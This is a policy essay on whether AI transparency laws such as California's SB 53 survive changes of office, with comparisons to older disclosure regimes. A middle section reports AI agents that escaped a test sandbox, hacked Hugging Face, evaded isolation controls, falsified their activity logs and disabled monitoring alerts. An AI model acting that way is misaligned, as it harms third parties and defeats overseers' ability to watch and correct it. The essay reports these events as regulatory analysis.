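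A better framework could have avoided much of the argument. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable safeguard. For example, if a model passed a certain score on an autonomy test, a specified protection would have to be in place. The Midas Project could then have argued from a test result instead of from the grammar of a policy document. However, OpenAI says it doesn't have a definitive test of autonomy.

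The dispute counts in the law's favor in one respect. An outside group compared OpenAI's promise with a new release and identified a possible violation within about a week. Before January 2026, the group could have accused OpenAI of breaking its word, but it would have had no comparable California statute to cite.

### The attacks of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar ones. The OpenAI incident seemed as strong a case as any in SB 53's first year of an event that the state should be told about.

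Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that none of the incidents at the three companies met the threshold.

Three of the four categories in the statutory definition require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported any of these from the Hugging Face attack. The fourth, deception of the developer, is more arguable. According to LawAI, the agents got round controls meant to isolate them, and some falsified the record of their own activity. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied, since this was a test of hacking ability. But the behavior must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk",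 which is harder to meet. LawAI thinks developers can't judge this with confidence, and concludes that the law will often miss incidents of this kind. It also says public information doesn't establish whether the internal model mainly responsible was above the 10^26 threshold.

Snow's reading of the text is reasonable, and OpenAI had already made the incident public by the time he spoke. But his statement affects the routine companies are now forming. If a similar escape happens in 2027, a company lawyer who prefers not to report it can quote a state official in support.

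OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, although the EU's AI Act also fits such incidents badly. Legislators had written its definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them, and the "serious harm to property" it covers seems to mean physical property. The Commission had addressed this in guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, and the code of practice OpenAI signed contains similar wording. Neither document is binding, but together they gave the company a reason to report without any change to the Act.

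LawAI still thinks Europe was partly lucky. The reporting duty applies most clearly to models on the European market, and the internal model mainly responsible for the attack wasn't meant for release. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, during the incident. OpenAI didn't report a May incident affecting RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health site.

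As far as outsiders can tell, California learned more from an investigation than from SB 53's portal. Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September, served a subpoena around the start of October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI responds that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on the allegations, and a loss of control isn't necessarily an attack on anyone.

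The suit's two claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is unconfirmed whether the complaint also relies on SB 53. The state seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the court might count violations differently, and the state also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and orders that would change how the company tests its models.

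Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial might also produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement could prevent this.

According to the complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In a good summary of internal-use risk, a company would tell the state about a weakness like this as soon as it knew of it. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI did so.

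Routine reporting under SB 53 is supposed to alert the state before an incident makes headlines, even if the Attorney General has no interest in the subject. The law's definition of an incident is too narrow to do that reliably. Older laws and a subpoena uncovered more than SB 53 did, so a critic could reasonably conclude that California didn't need it, but Bonta was investigating an attack that OpenAI had already made public. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web.

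### How much of the compliance is empty?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how compliance becomes empty under training-data disclosure laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used. It finds gaps between what legislators want and what they require companies to disclose, between the written duty and its enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in behavior.

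SB 53 has the same gaps. Legislators wanted to know how likely the largest models are to cause a catastrophe, but they required only a summary of whatever assessment the company made. Enforcement is difficult because companies hold the evidence. A regulator who has only a finished model can't easily tell what data went into it, and Shen and colleagues think workers and suppliers who know that a disclosure is false may have to prompt the checks. Similarly, under SB 53, an outsider can't tell whether a company ran a safety test as described, so the law's protection for whistleblowers is an important part of its enforcement. A single year is too short to separate the law's effect on behavior from the effect of the attacks.

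Still, large companies often seem to file what a statute requires before anyone threatens to enforce it. AB 2013 was still unenforced when Sokhansanj wrote about it, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their disclosures, while xAI had sued to block the law. The documents about GPT-5.3-Codex also contained enough detail for critics to build a serious case against OpenAI.

The published documents look thin but still useful to a determined reader. The confidential filings are more worrying because the law requires little detail in an incident report, and nobody outside the government and the companies can check the filings' quality. If Cal OES has ever told a developer that a summary was inadequate, it could say so in its yearly report without naming the company.

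### Signs that a duty has become routine

California's first yearly incident report is due while Newsom is still governor, so officials who answer to him will have prepared it. Even if it appears on time, it will be weaker evidence that the law can outlast him than the second report, which is due after the office has worked under his successor for almost a year.

The contents will also show whether anyone is doing the work. An outsider could learn little from a report that said only that there were no critical safety incidents. If it added that the office had received 40 submissions, and gave the most common reasons they didn't qualify, the outsider would know that someone had read them.

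Outsiders can also track staffing. Hochul introduced New York's first full-time official at a press conference, when the law had her full attention. It will be stronger evidence that the work has become routine if he leaves in 2029 and the department advertises his job and fills it within a few months, without a press announcement. A budget that still pays for the work in its third year will also be stronger evidence than first-year funding alone.

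Any developer will publish a transparency report with a flagship model, since journalists will look for it. Reporting has become routine if the company also publishes one when it substantially updates an older model, which attracts little attention. The company should also publish changes to its framework within 30 days and give specific reasons, even when the changes are embarrassing.

Enforcement becomes routine when the state acts on small failures. A modest penalty for a late form is better evidence that someone is tracking deadlines than a lawsuit over a famous attack, which shows that an Attorney General is paying attention. The first such penalty may well come from New York, where DIGIT can impose the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement after notice and a hearing, without waiting for the Attorney General to sue.

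## Keeping users and supporters

Officials who process filings out of habit can keep a mandate running under an indifferent governor, but they can do little if the legislature or their own superiors decide to cut it. Someone outside the office has to notice the cut and have a reason to fight it. After Newsom and Wiener leave state office, those defenders will mostly be people who use the disclosures and companies that have come to like the law.

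### Why disclosure laws tend to decay

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) builds on the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that when a policy puts large costs on a few organizations and spreads small benefits over many people, the organizations have a much stronger reason to fight it than the beneficiaries have to defend it. Most disclosure laws fit this pattern. A food company pays to test and label its products, while each shopper gains only a little. Legislators therefore tend to pass such laws after a disaster or scandal, when public anger briefly outweighs lobbying. Because the anger fades while the companies keep lobbying, Fung and colleagues expect many of these laws to erode.

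Transparency laws don't inevitably erode. Users may organize, or existing groups may discover that the data helps them. A new crisis may revive public demand. Some companies may also decide that better disclosure gives them an advantage over competitors, which would split the opposition.

The 2002 paper examines six cases in detail and assesses twelve American systems on the three tests of sustainability: use, accuracy and scope. The table gives the results for nine of the twelve systems.

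| What organizations disclose | More use? | More accurate? | Wider scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances (1933) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mortgage lending (1975) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car safety (1978) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic releases (1986) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Campaign donations (1973) | Yes | Held back by loopholes | Yes |
| Nutrition in packaged food (1994) | Rose, then slipped | No | Only for allergens |
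| Workplace chemicals (1983) | By companies, not workers | Somewhat | No |
| Union finances (1959) | No | No | Barely |
| Plant closings (1988) | No | No | No |

*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of the same scholars' later book *Full Disclosure*, rates fifteen transparency systems on the strength of their organized users and on how many disclosers benefit. Mortgage lending and nutrition labels do well on both, so they have the best prospects. Campaign finance has strong users, but the politicians who must disclose would rather not, and its rules advance and retreat with each scandal. Union finance does badly on both.

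Union members had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page for reports of more than a hundred pages. In 1997 the Labor Department received only 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million members, and most users over the years were academics or business groups. When the Bush administration demanded more detail in 2003, its support came from nonunion businesses, and some longtime campaigners for union democracy opposed the change.

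Mortgage disclosure started with less support in Congress than SB 53 had in California, passing the Senate 47–45 over the banks' opposition. Two years later, Congress told regulators to consider how well a bank served poor neighborhoods when it asked to merge with another. Community groups could then use the lending figures to threaten a bank's merger. Banks committed $8.8 billion to poor neighborhoods between 1977 and 1991, and more than $1.09 trillion between 1992 and 2000. In 1989 the same groups helped persuade Congress to add applicants' race, sex and income to the disclosures, including for applicants the banks had turned down.

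The theory is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The same three scholars judged both how strong the users were and whether the system improved, and did so in hindsight, when it's easy to find strong users behind a success. Their verdicts are also inconsistent. In the 2002 paper, they describe toxic release reporting as having become more accurate in the text, but not in the table. All but one of the twelve systems had become law, and none of those laws had been repealed, so the study can help explain why some laws grow and others stagnate, but not why some disappear.

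### The Toxics Release Inventory

The toxic release law is a useful comparison for SB 53 because an unsympathetic administration cut it back. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A month later, Americans learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Another leak there soon sent dozens of people to the hospital, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

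Congress responded in 1986 with a law on chemical emergencies. One small part of the law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals that each factory releases. Senators Robert Stafford, Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen supported the inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would have to run it, considered it burdensome paperwork, and manufacturers persuaded Congress to narrow it.

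The data soon attracted users whom few of its designers had expected. Journalists and local groups ranked the worst factories, and companies such as Monsanto and 3M promised large reductions. Environmental groups built websites where people could look up their own neighborhood. According to GAO, nearly all of the EPA's program offices used the inventory too. States used it to set fees and plan for emergencies, and investment firms used it to choose companies. The Internal Revenue Service used it to find businesses that owed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. Congress and the Clinton administration both expanded the reporting during the 1990s.

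Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office pressed the EPA to reduce the paperwork. Factories had been allowed to use a short form for a chemical if they released no more than 500 pounds of it in a year. In December 2006, the EPA raised that limit to 2,000 pounds for most chemicals. Under the old rule, if a factory released 1,900 pounds of a solvent into the air, its neighbors could look up both the amount and where it went. The new rule let the factory file the short form as long as its total waste of the solvent was no more than 5,000 pounds. The database would then show 1,000 pounds, the midpoint of the permitted range, whatever the factory had released.

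The EPA defended the change by pointing out that it affected less than 1% of the pounds reported nationally. GAO calculated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop reporting details, and that the public could lose more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed reports. Both calculations can be right, because small factories add little to the national total but one may be the only source that matters to a particular town. Someone who wanted to raise a threshold in an AI law could make the same argument as the EPA, since the exempted companies would probably account for a small share of AI use.

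More than 100,000 people and organizations commented on the EPA's plans, and only about 30 supported them. The agency dropped a proposal to collect the reports every second year and softened the increase in the limit, but went ahead with the rest. GAO found that senior managers had skipped several of the agency's own procedures. The staff group drafting the rule had already rejected the higher limit because of the data that would be lost, so nobody had analyzed its costs and benefits.

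A dozen states sued, the Sun Journal reported. Lautenberg and two other lawmakers introduced a bill to reverse the rule, and the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2007) recommended it that December, with a minority dissenting. The bill didn't become law while Bush was president. On 1 March 2009, hundreds of civic groups and individuals asked the EPA to restore the old reporting, according to SEJ's *Groups Call On EPA To Settle Suit, Restore TRI* (2009). Ten days later, President Obama signed a spending act that restored it.

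The change took up 13 lines of that act, according to Turnbaugh's *TRI Restored* (2009). The EPA put the old limits back in April. In *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009), Crowell & Moring told companies to prepare fuller reports for that July, so the reduced reporting seems to have affected two years of data.

Lautenberg was still in the Senate when the reporting was restored, so this case doesn't show that the law could survive the loss of its champions. "In 1986, I wrote the law," he said in a statement published by Rep. Pallone's office, and he also wrote the provision that restored the reporting. Stafford and Bentsen had left long before. One remaining champion was enough to get 13 lines into a bill that Congress had to pass anyway, but nobody can know whether another senator would have done the same.

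The users had some success before he did. In 2006, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, public opposition helped persuade the EPA to abandon part of its plan. Undoing the rest took a new president and a senator who cared. This suggests that organized users can limit the damage under a hostile administration but need allies with votes to repair it. Wiener won't be able to write such a repair into a California budget bill from Washington, so SB 53's users will need to find another legislator to do it.

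### Who uses the AI disclosures

Toxic release reports interest people because they live near the factories. Reports on AI models have no such local audience, and the catastrophes that the three state laws cover haven't happened to anyone. The most visible users so far are a small number of skilled researchers, journalists and watchdog groups such as SaferAI and the Midas Project.

Investors could become powerful users of AI developers' disclosures. Pension funds and other large investors have helped to defend and extend corporate financial disclosure because their own money depends on it. Shareholders in an AI developer have a similar interest in knowing whether it might lose control of a model and face a lawsuit. Insurers could also ask to see a developer's framework before covering a business that relies on its models. It is unconfirmed whether any investor or insurer has yet based a decision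 on these documents, and large investors may have less need for them because they can usually question the company privately.

Business customers might also seek information privately instead of supporting a transparency law. After a 1999 report estimated that hospital errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, General Motors, General Electric and other large employers had good reason to want each hospital's errors reported publicly. Doctors and hospitals opposed this. Instead of campaigning for a law, large employers formed the Leapfrog Group to put pressure on hospitals as customers, and some sent their employees guides to local hospitals. The push for public reporting collapsed within months. A bank that buys an AI system could write its questions into the contract and leave others to defend SB 53.

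The content of the reports is also a problem for these customers. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) finds that disclosure is generally effective only when it becomes part of decisions people already make. Los Angeles County's restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, and hospitals admitted fewer people with food-related illnesses. AI developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a model, so customers can read it when deciding whether to use the model. But the bank probably wants to know how often the model will get a customer's account wrong, and the report's risk summaries cover only catastrophes.

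Governments may be the most promising users, as they were for the toxics inventory. Officials elsewhere can read the published frameworks without passing a law. California could also copy the mortgage example and tie the disclosures to something companies want. If state agencies had to consider a developer's framework, and how well the developer had followed it, before buying its models, rival bidders would have a commercial reason to look for gaps.

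The confidential filings can't attract outside users in this way. Newspapers and investors have never seen the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, so they wouldn't miss them. If the theory is right, this makes the summaries easier to cut than the published documents, even though the summaries cover models the public has no other way to learn about.

Organized groups support SB 53 more than they use its disclosures. The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project campaigned for the law, and labor unions supported it too. Encode also uses the disclosures to some extent, as its part in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Unions have less use for them. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm* (Nichols, 2026) reports that half of Americans fear that AI will put someone they know out of work. A catastrophic risk summary doesn't help with that. Unions may well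 defend the law if asked, but they will probably put more effort into bills about jobs.

### Why companies support or oppose the laws

Uniform rules appeal to companies that sell nationwide. Food processors came to support federal nutrition labels partly because they feared conflicting state requirements, and New York's alignment with California likewise makes compliance easier for AI developers. But companies that support a state law for the sake of uniformity may prefer a single federal rule.

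A company may also support disclosure because it burdens competitors more, which may partly explain Anthropic's support for SB 53. In Los Angeles, restaurant associations that had opposed hygiene grades later fought to stop other restaurants from getting exemptions. Reputation can also matter. In 2002, during the accounting scandals, Coca-Cola announced that it would count stock options as an expense, which lowered its reported profit but appealed to worried investors.

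Opponents have ordinary reasons too. Detailed reports cost money, may help competitors and can embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. The venture capital firm a16z and the AI company Perplexity help fund Leading the Future, a political action committee (PAC) that favors the AI industry. a16z invests in many young companies and presumably worries about rules they might have to follow if they grow. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", according to Transformer.

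OpenAI's position has changed the most. According to The Next Web, the company once fought SB 53, although it wasn't on the legislature's list of formal opponents in September 2025. By May 2026 it was supporting the stricter Illinois bill, and after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to toughen SB 53. Yet its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among Leading the Future's funders. They donated personally, not on the company's behalf, but a legislator might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's support will last.

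Anthropic favored SB 53 in 2025 and by June 2026 was asking for much more, including compulsory outside tests.

Fung and colleagues would expect some companies to change sides, since companies can discover benefits from disclosure after a law takes effect. Consistent with this, OpenAI supported Illinois's bill once it was already complying with California's law. But it asked for a tougher law while under heavy criticism for the attacks, when it had reasons to sound cooperative. Its position after the criticism dies down will be better evidence of whether it has changed sides.

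### The money in New York's 12th district

A law also needs politicians who expect to gain from defending it. The June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district tested this, because Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran on AI safety. AI-related PACs spent more than $27 million on the race, according to Transformer.

| Who spent | For or against Bores | Amount | Where the money came from |
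|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against | More than $8 million | Funders include a16z, the Brockmans and Perplexity |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | More than $13 million | Part of a network indirectly funded by Anthropic |
| You Can Push Back | For | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive |
| DREAM NYC | For | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety |

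Employees of AI companies gave at least another $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. According to another Transformer headline, Anthropic's own donations can't be used to influence elections, so the $13 million shouldn't be read as the company's contribution to Bores.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points. The two sides had roughly equal outside support, at about $18 million for Lasher's and $19 million for Bores's. Bores's side outspent the industry's Leading the Future by more than two to one, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put at least $10 million behind Lasher. The result therefore doesn't show that the industry's money beat Bores or that safety money is useless.

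Leading the Future seems to have hoped to deter other politicians as well as defeat Bores. The crypto industry's PAC, Fairshake, had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and his defeat became a warning to others. Bores may have been a poor target for the same strategy. His odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote, and the attacks had brought him national publicity and millions of dollars in help. Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, so some of Bores's gain probably came from a drop in other candidates' odds.

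The polls don't show why Bores lost. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. Independent polls in May had him at most four points behind, and some had him ahead. Much of the money supporting him arrived late, and he finished about where the less favorable May polls had put him. Voters had many reasons to choose someone else, since the field also included a Kennedy and a prominent Republican critic of Donald Trump, and Lasher had the retiring congressman's backing.

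Lasher didn't run as the industry's candidate, either. In his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from "either of you", meaning the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race. He also supports a national moratorium on building data centers.

A cautious politician could conclude that promoting an AI law won't win an election by itself and may attract millions of dollars in attacks, but needn't end in humiliation. Bores's loss didn't deter Governor Pritzker from signing Illinois's law about two weeks later, but this is a weak test of deterrence because the legislature had passed the bill before the primary. The number of state legislators who volunteer to sponsor AI bills in 2027 will be better evidence.

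### Does company support make a law safe but weak?

A skeptic might say that Anthropic and OpenAI support these laws because the laws require so little. On this view, support from regulated companies helps a mandate survive but also keeps it from becoming useful.

In the cases of nutrition labels and mortgage disclosure, pressure from users seems to have done more to strengthen the law than support from companies did. Some food companies support nutrition labels, and *Full Disclosure* counts the labels among the most politically secure disclosure systems. But Congress exempted restaurants and fast food, left out fresh meat, and in 1994 gave dietary supplements easier treatment just as their sales were growing fast. In the 2002 scoring, the labels hadn't become more accurate, and their scope had widened only for allergens. Mortgage disclosure improved on every measure even though banks continued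 to oppose it, although some banks eventually supported it.

SB 53 also partly fits, since Anthropic defended it as making existing practice compulsory. Fung and colleagues note that some supporters of disclosure laws see them as a way to stave off more intrusive regulation. The danger for SB 53 is that a future legislature will treat it as proof that California has already dealt with the problem.

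Illinois is the best counterexample, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its bill even though it requires a yearly audit. Their support may be self-interested, but the audit still makes the law stronger. A law that begins weak can also become stronger. Manufacturers helped narrow the toxics inventory in 1986, but by the end of the 1990s it covered more than twice as many chemicals.

The November proposals are a clearer test of OpenAI's support for transparency laws. Their wider reporting rule might have required the company to file a separate report on each of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit. If OpenAI supports that rule in 2027 without asking for exceptions that would cover its own tests, it will be hard to argue that the company only supports laws that place no burden on it.

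## Handing the mandate to new officials

Users and companies that support a disclosure law can protest when someone weakens it, but only people in office can repair it. Newsom and Wiener have done that work for SB 53, along with several more routine jobs that began after the law passed. An office or a committee can take over some of these jobs, but others need a person who wants to do them.

### A champion's work after the law passes

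Each year the governor proposes a budget and legislators revise it, and cutting the few jobs that involve reading AI filings inside a large emergency agency is an easy way to save money. A champion of the law notices the cut and asks for the money back. New York has largely removed the need for this by making large developers pay for the office. California hasn't, so after January someone on a budget committee has to know that these staff exist and what they do.

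Committees are well placed to question agencies because they have their own staff and can call witnesses no matter who is governor. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chairs a committee on privacy and technology, could ask Cal OES in 2027 whether it still thinks an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls below the reporting threshold. But his committee oversees many laws, and Wiener would probably ask a better follow-up question because he knows what he expected the office to do.

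The job of correcting a law is harder to hand over. An office can recommend new wording, but a legislator has to introduce the bill and collect the votes, and legislators get little credit for fixing someone else's law.

Lawmakers can put some of their intentions in writing. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. If a lobbyist in 2030 claims that the $500 million revenue threshold reflects a settled judgment that small companies are safe, a new legislator can point to that finding. The California State Assembly analysis also records that lawmakers dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, not because anyone had shown that audits don't work. Neither document explains why Wiener gave up one provision and kept another.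 He and his staff know, and so does Encode, which worked on the bill with him and isn't subject to term limits, though it can't vote on legislation.

A champion's standing is the hardest thing to pass on to a successor. In September 2026 Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in asking AI companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Bores, Gounardes and Didech added that they did not see a pact as a replacement for government action, which they expected to be too slow. Wiener, Bores and Didech could speak as the people behind the three state laws. A successor could make the same request, but reporters and companies would have less reason to listen.

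### How officials try to bind their successors

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators can't watch an agency closely and may not be in power for long, so they choose procedures that will keep it pursuing their goals without their supervision. These procedures determine whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs and who can challenge its decisions. They also give the groups that supported the law a permanent place in the process, so the agency keeps hearing from them after the legislators have left.

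SB 53 relies partly on people outside government. The Midas Project used documents published under the law to challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Department of Technology must hear from academics as well as companies before it advises on the law's definitions.

These procedures don't always favor the people they were meant to. The political scientist Steven Balla tested the theory in 1998 on a federal rule that reset Medicare's payments to doctors. He found little sign that the comment process gave an advantage to the doctors Congress had set out to help. Opponents can also use an open procedure, and they often have more lawyers.

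Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out another difficulty in a 1989 commentary on this research. Officials may pursue their own aims, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Legislators can limit it by keeping an agency dependent on them through yearly budgets, frequent hearings and the power to overrule its decisions. But the next majority inherits the same controls and may use them to gut the law. Shepsle developed the point in a 1992 article and called this danger coalitional drift. An independent board with long terms and its own income is safer from a new majority, but its members are freer to ignore what the original majority wanted.

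A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 points means that an office does everything the law's authors hoped for.

| Design | The original coalition stays | A new coalition takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Office dependent on elected officials | 95 | 40 |
| Independent board | 75 | 65 |

If the chance of a new coalition is 20%, the dependent office has an expected score of 84 (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40) and the board has 73. If the chance is 60%, the dependent office scores 62 and the board 69. Their expected scores are equal at about 44%. A legislator who expects to stay in power should therefore choose the dependent office, and one who expects to lose should choose the board.

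Legislators can partly avoid this choice by writing the details into the statute, where neither officials nor a hostile governor can change them alone. But those details go out of date as technology changes. If such a law began at 95 points and lost 8 a year for this reason, it would be at 71 after three years, below the independent board. In less than a year, SB 53's definition of an incident failed to cover the events that Californians most wanted to hear about.

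In California, a hostile majority is unlikely, which seems to favor the dependent office. But Cal OES depends on the governor, term limits guarantee a new governor within eight years, and even an indifferent governor can allow the office to neglect its work. The Attorney General gives the law some protection, but he can't easily sue over reports that nobody at Cal OES has read.

### Section 1504, the oil and mining payments rule

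One of the two senators who championed Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act left the Senate before any company had filed a report under it. Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, wanted to expose the money that companies pay governments for oil, gas and minerals. In some poor countries with rich deposits, officials can steal this money because citizens don't know how much comes in. The provision ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to make the companies that report to it disclose these payments by government and by project.

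On 21 July 2010, President Obama signed Dodd-Frank, a financial reform much larger than the payments provision it contained. Lugar voted against the act as a whole, as did nearly every other Republican senator. So the provision had a champion in each party, but it was part of a law that Republicans wanted to undo.

The SEC had 270 days to write the rule, until 17 April 2011. It missed the deadline by 16 months, although both champions were still in the Senate. Oxfam America, an anti-poverty group, sued over the delay in May 2012, and the commissioners adopted a rule 2–1 that August. By then Lugar had lost his primary to Richard Mourdock, a more conservative Republican who attacked Lugar's willingness to work with Democrats. Lugar left the Senate on 3 January 2013.

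The oil industry's main trade association and other business groups had already challenged the rule in court. On 2 July 2013 Judge John Bates struck it down, holding that the SEC had misread the statute as forcing it to publish each company's full report, and that it hadn't properly justified refusing an exemption for countries that ban such disclosures. Cardin and Lugar could explain what they had meant, but courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law after it has passed, so clearer wording in the 2010 statute would have helped more than having Lugar still in office in 2013.

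The SEC was slow to write a replacement, so Oxfam sued again, and in September 2015 another federal judge ordered the agency to set a timetable. The SEC adopted its second rule on 27 June 2016. The first reports would have covered financial years ending on or after 30 September 2018.

Congress acted first. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent federal rule by simple majorities, with no filibuster, if the president agrees. In early 2017 the act covered rules that agencies had sent to Congress since about 13 June 2016. The SEC had finished its payments rule about two weeks too late to avoid this. The House voted 235–187 to cancel the rule on 1 February 2017. The Senate followed two days later, voting 52–47 along party lines, and President Trump signed the resolution on 14 February.

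Congress canceled the rule but left Section 1504 in place, so the SEC still had to write a new one. The Congressional Review Act barred any rule that was "substantially the same". On 16 December 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to adopt a third version, which exempted smaller companies, gave all companies more time to report and defined a project much more broadly. If a company paid $40 million under one onshore oil contract and $5 million under another in the same province, the 2016 rule would have required it to report each payment separately. The 2020 rule lets it report $45 million for the province, so a local journalist can't check what it paid under either contract.

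The first reports were due more than thirteen years after the law passed. Companies whose financial year ended in March 2023 had to report by that December, and the large oil companies, whose years end in December, had until 26 September 2024. By then Shell and BP had been publishing their payments under British rules for about eight years. The European Union had adopted similar requirements in 2013, and Canada had followed. Companies were reporting under these copies long before they had to report under the American original, which is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a California law that New York and Illinois have copied.

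Lugar's departure seems to explain little of this. The SEC missed its deadline while he was in office, and the judge in 2013 was interpreting a text that no senator could change alone. Lugar might have mattered in the 2017 vote, because his term would have run until 2019 if he had won in 2012. But the seat had gone to a Democrat, Joe Donnelly, after Mourdock lost the general election, and no Democrat voted to cancel the rule, so Lugar's own vote would not have changed the result. To save the rule, he would have had to persuade three other Republicans to switch, which would have made the vote 49–50.

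Party control explains what happened to the rule much better than Lugar's departure does. Congress cancelled the rule within a month of Republicans holding the presidency and both chambers, and a Republican majority on the SEC wrote the weaker replacement. Still, the two explanations overlap, because Lugar lost his primary as his party moved away from politicians like him, and that shift also made it easier for Republicans to cancel a rule he had championed. The SEC's delay also mattered a great deal. If the agency had finished its second rule a month earlier, Congress would have needed ordinary legislation to remove it, which Democrats could have filibustered.

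Cardin stayed in the Senate until January 2025, but Congress still canceled his rule, which shows the risk of relying too much on a surviving champion. Lautenberg restored the toxic release reports in 2009 because his party had just won the presidency and already held Congress, whereas Cardin was in the minority when his rule was canceled. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2021 and could have used the Congressional Review Act against the 2020 rule, but did not. They may have feared that canceling a second rule would leave the SEC with even less room to write a good one.

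SB 53 has a large advantage over Section 1504 because its duties bind developers directly. Companies couldn't wait for an agency to write a rule, and opponents had no rule to attack in court or cancel. The stricter system that Newsom's advisers proposed in November would need state standards and licenses for evaluators. If legislators pass it, much of the law would depend on unfinished agency work, as Section 1504 did.

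Oxfam's approach is also worth copying. It twice made an agency act, as a champion would, and needed only a fixed deadline and a court willing to hear the case. California courts can order officials to perform a clear legal duty, and they often let members of the public ask for such an order. If Cal OES failed to publish its yearly incident report, an advocacy group could probably go to court. The group would have a much weaker case if the office published the report on time but read the filings badly, because a judge can't easily order officials to read them with more care.

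### From Newsom to Becerra

Newsom signed his order for stronger AI rules on 18 September 2026, but neither candidate to succeed him as California's governor would commit to them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines*. Steve Hilton, the Republican, called a compulsory kill switch "a gimmick". He had said he was very interested in outside monitoring of AI companies, but a day later he stopped short of endorsing it. He supported Newsom's expert panel and said he would convene one himself.

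Xavier Becerra, the Democrat, had been the state's attorney general and then federal health secretary. His campaign said he would actively enforce the existing AI safety laws and close gaps in them, but his spokesperson didn't reply when asked whether he would carry out the panel's recommendations. Encode had donated to his campaign, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 53, had endorsed him. With supporters on both sides of the issue and a lead of 22 percentage points, he could be vague without hurting his campaign. Both candidates thought AI needed more regulation, so the election doesn't seem to have put SB 53 at risk.

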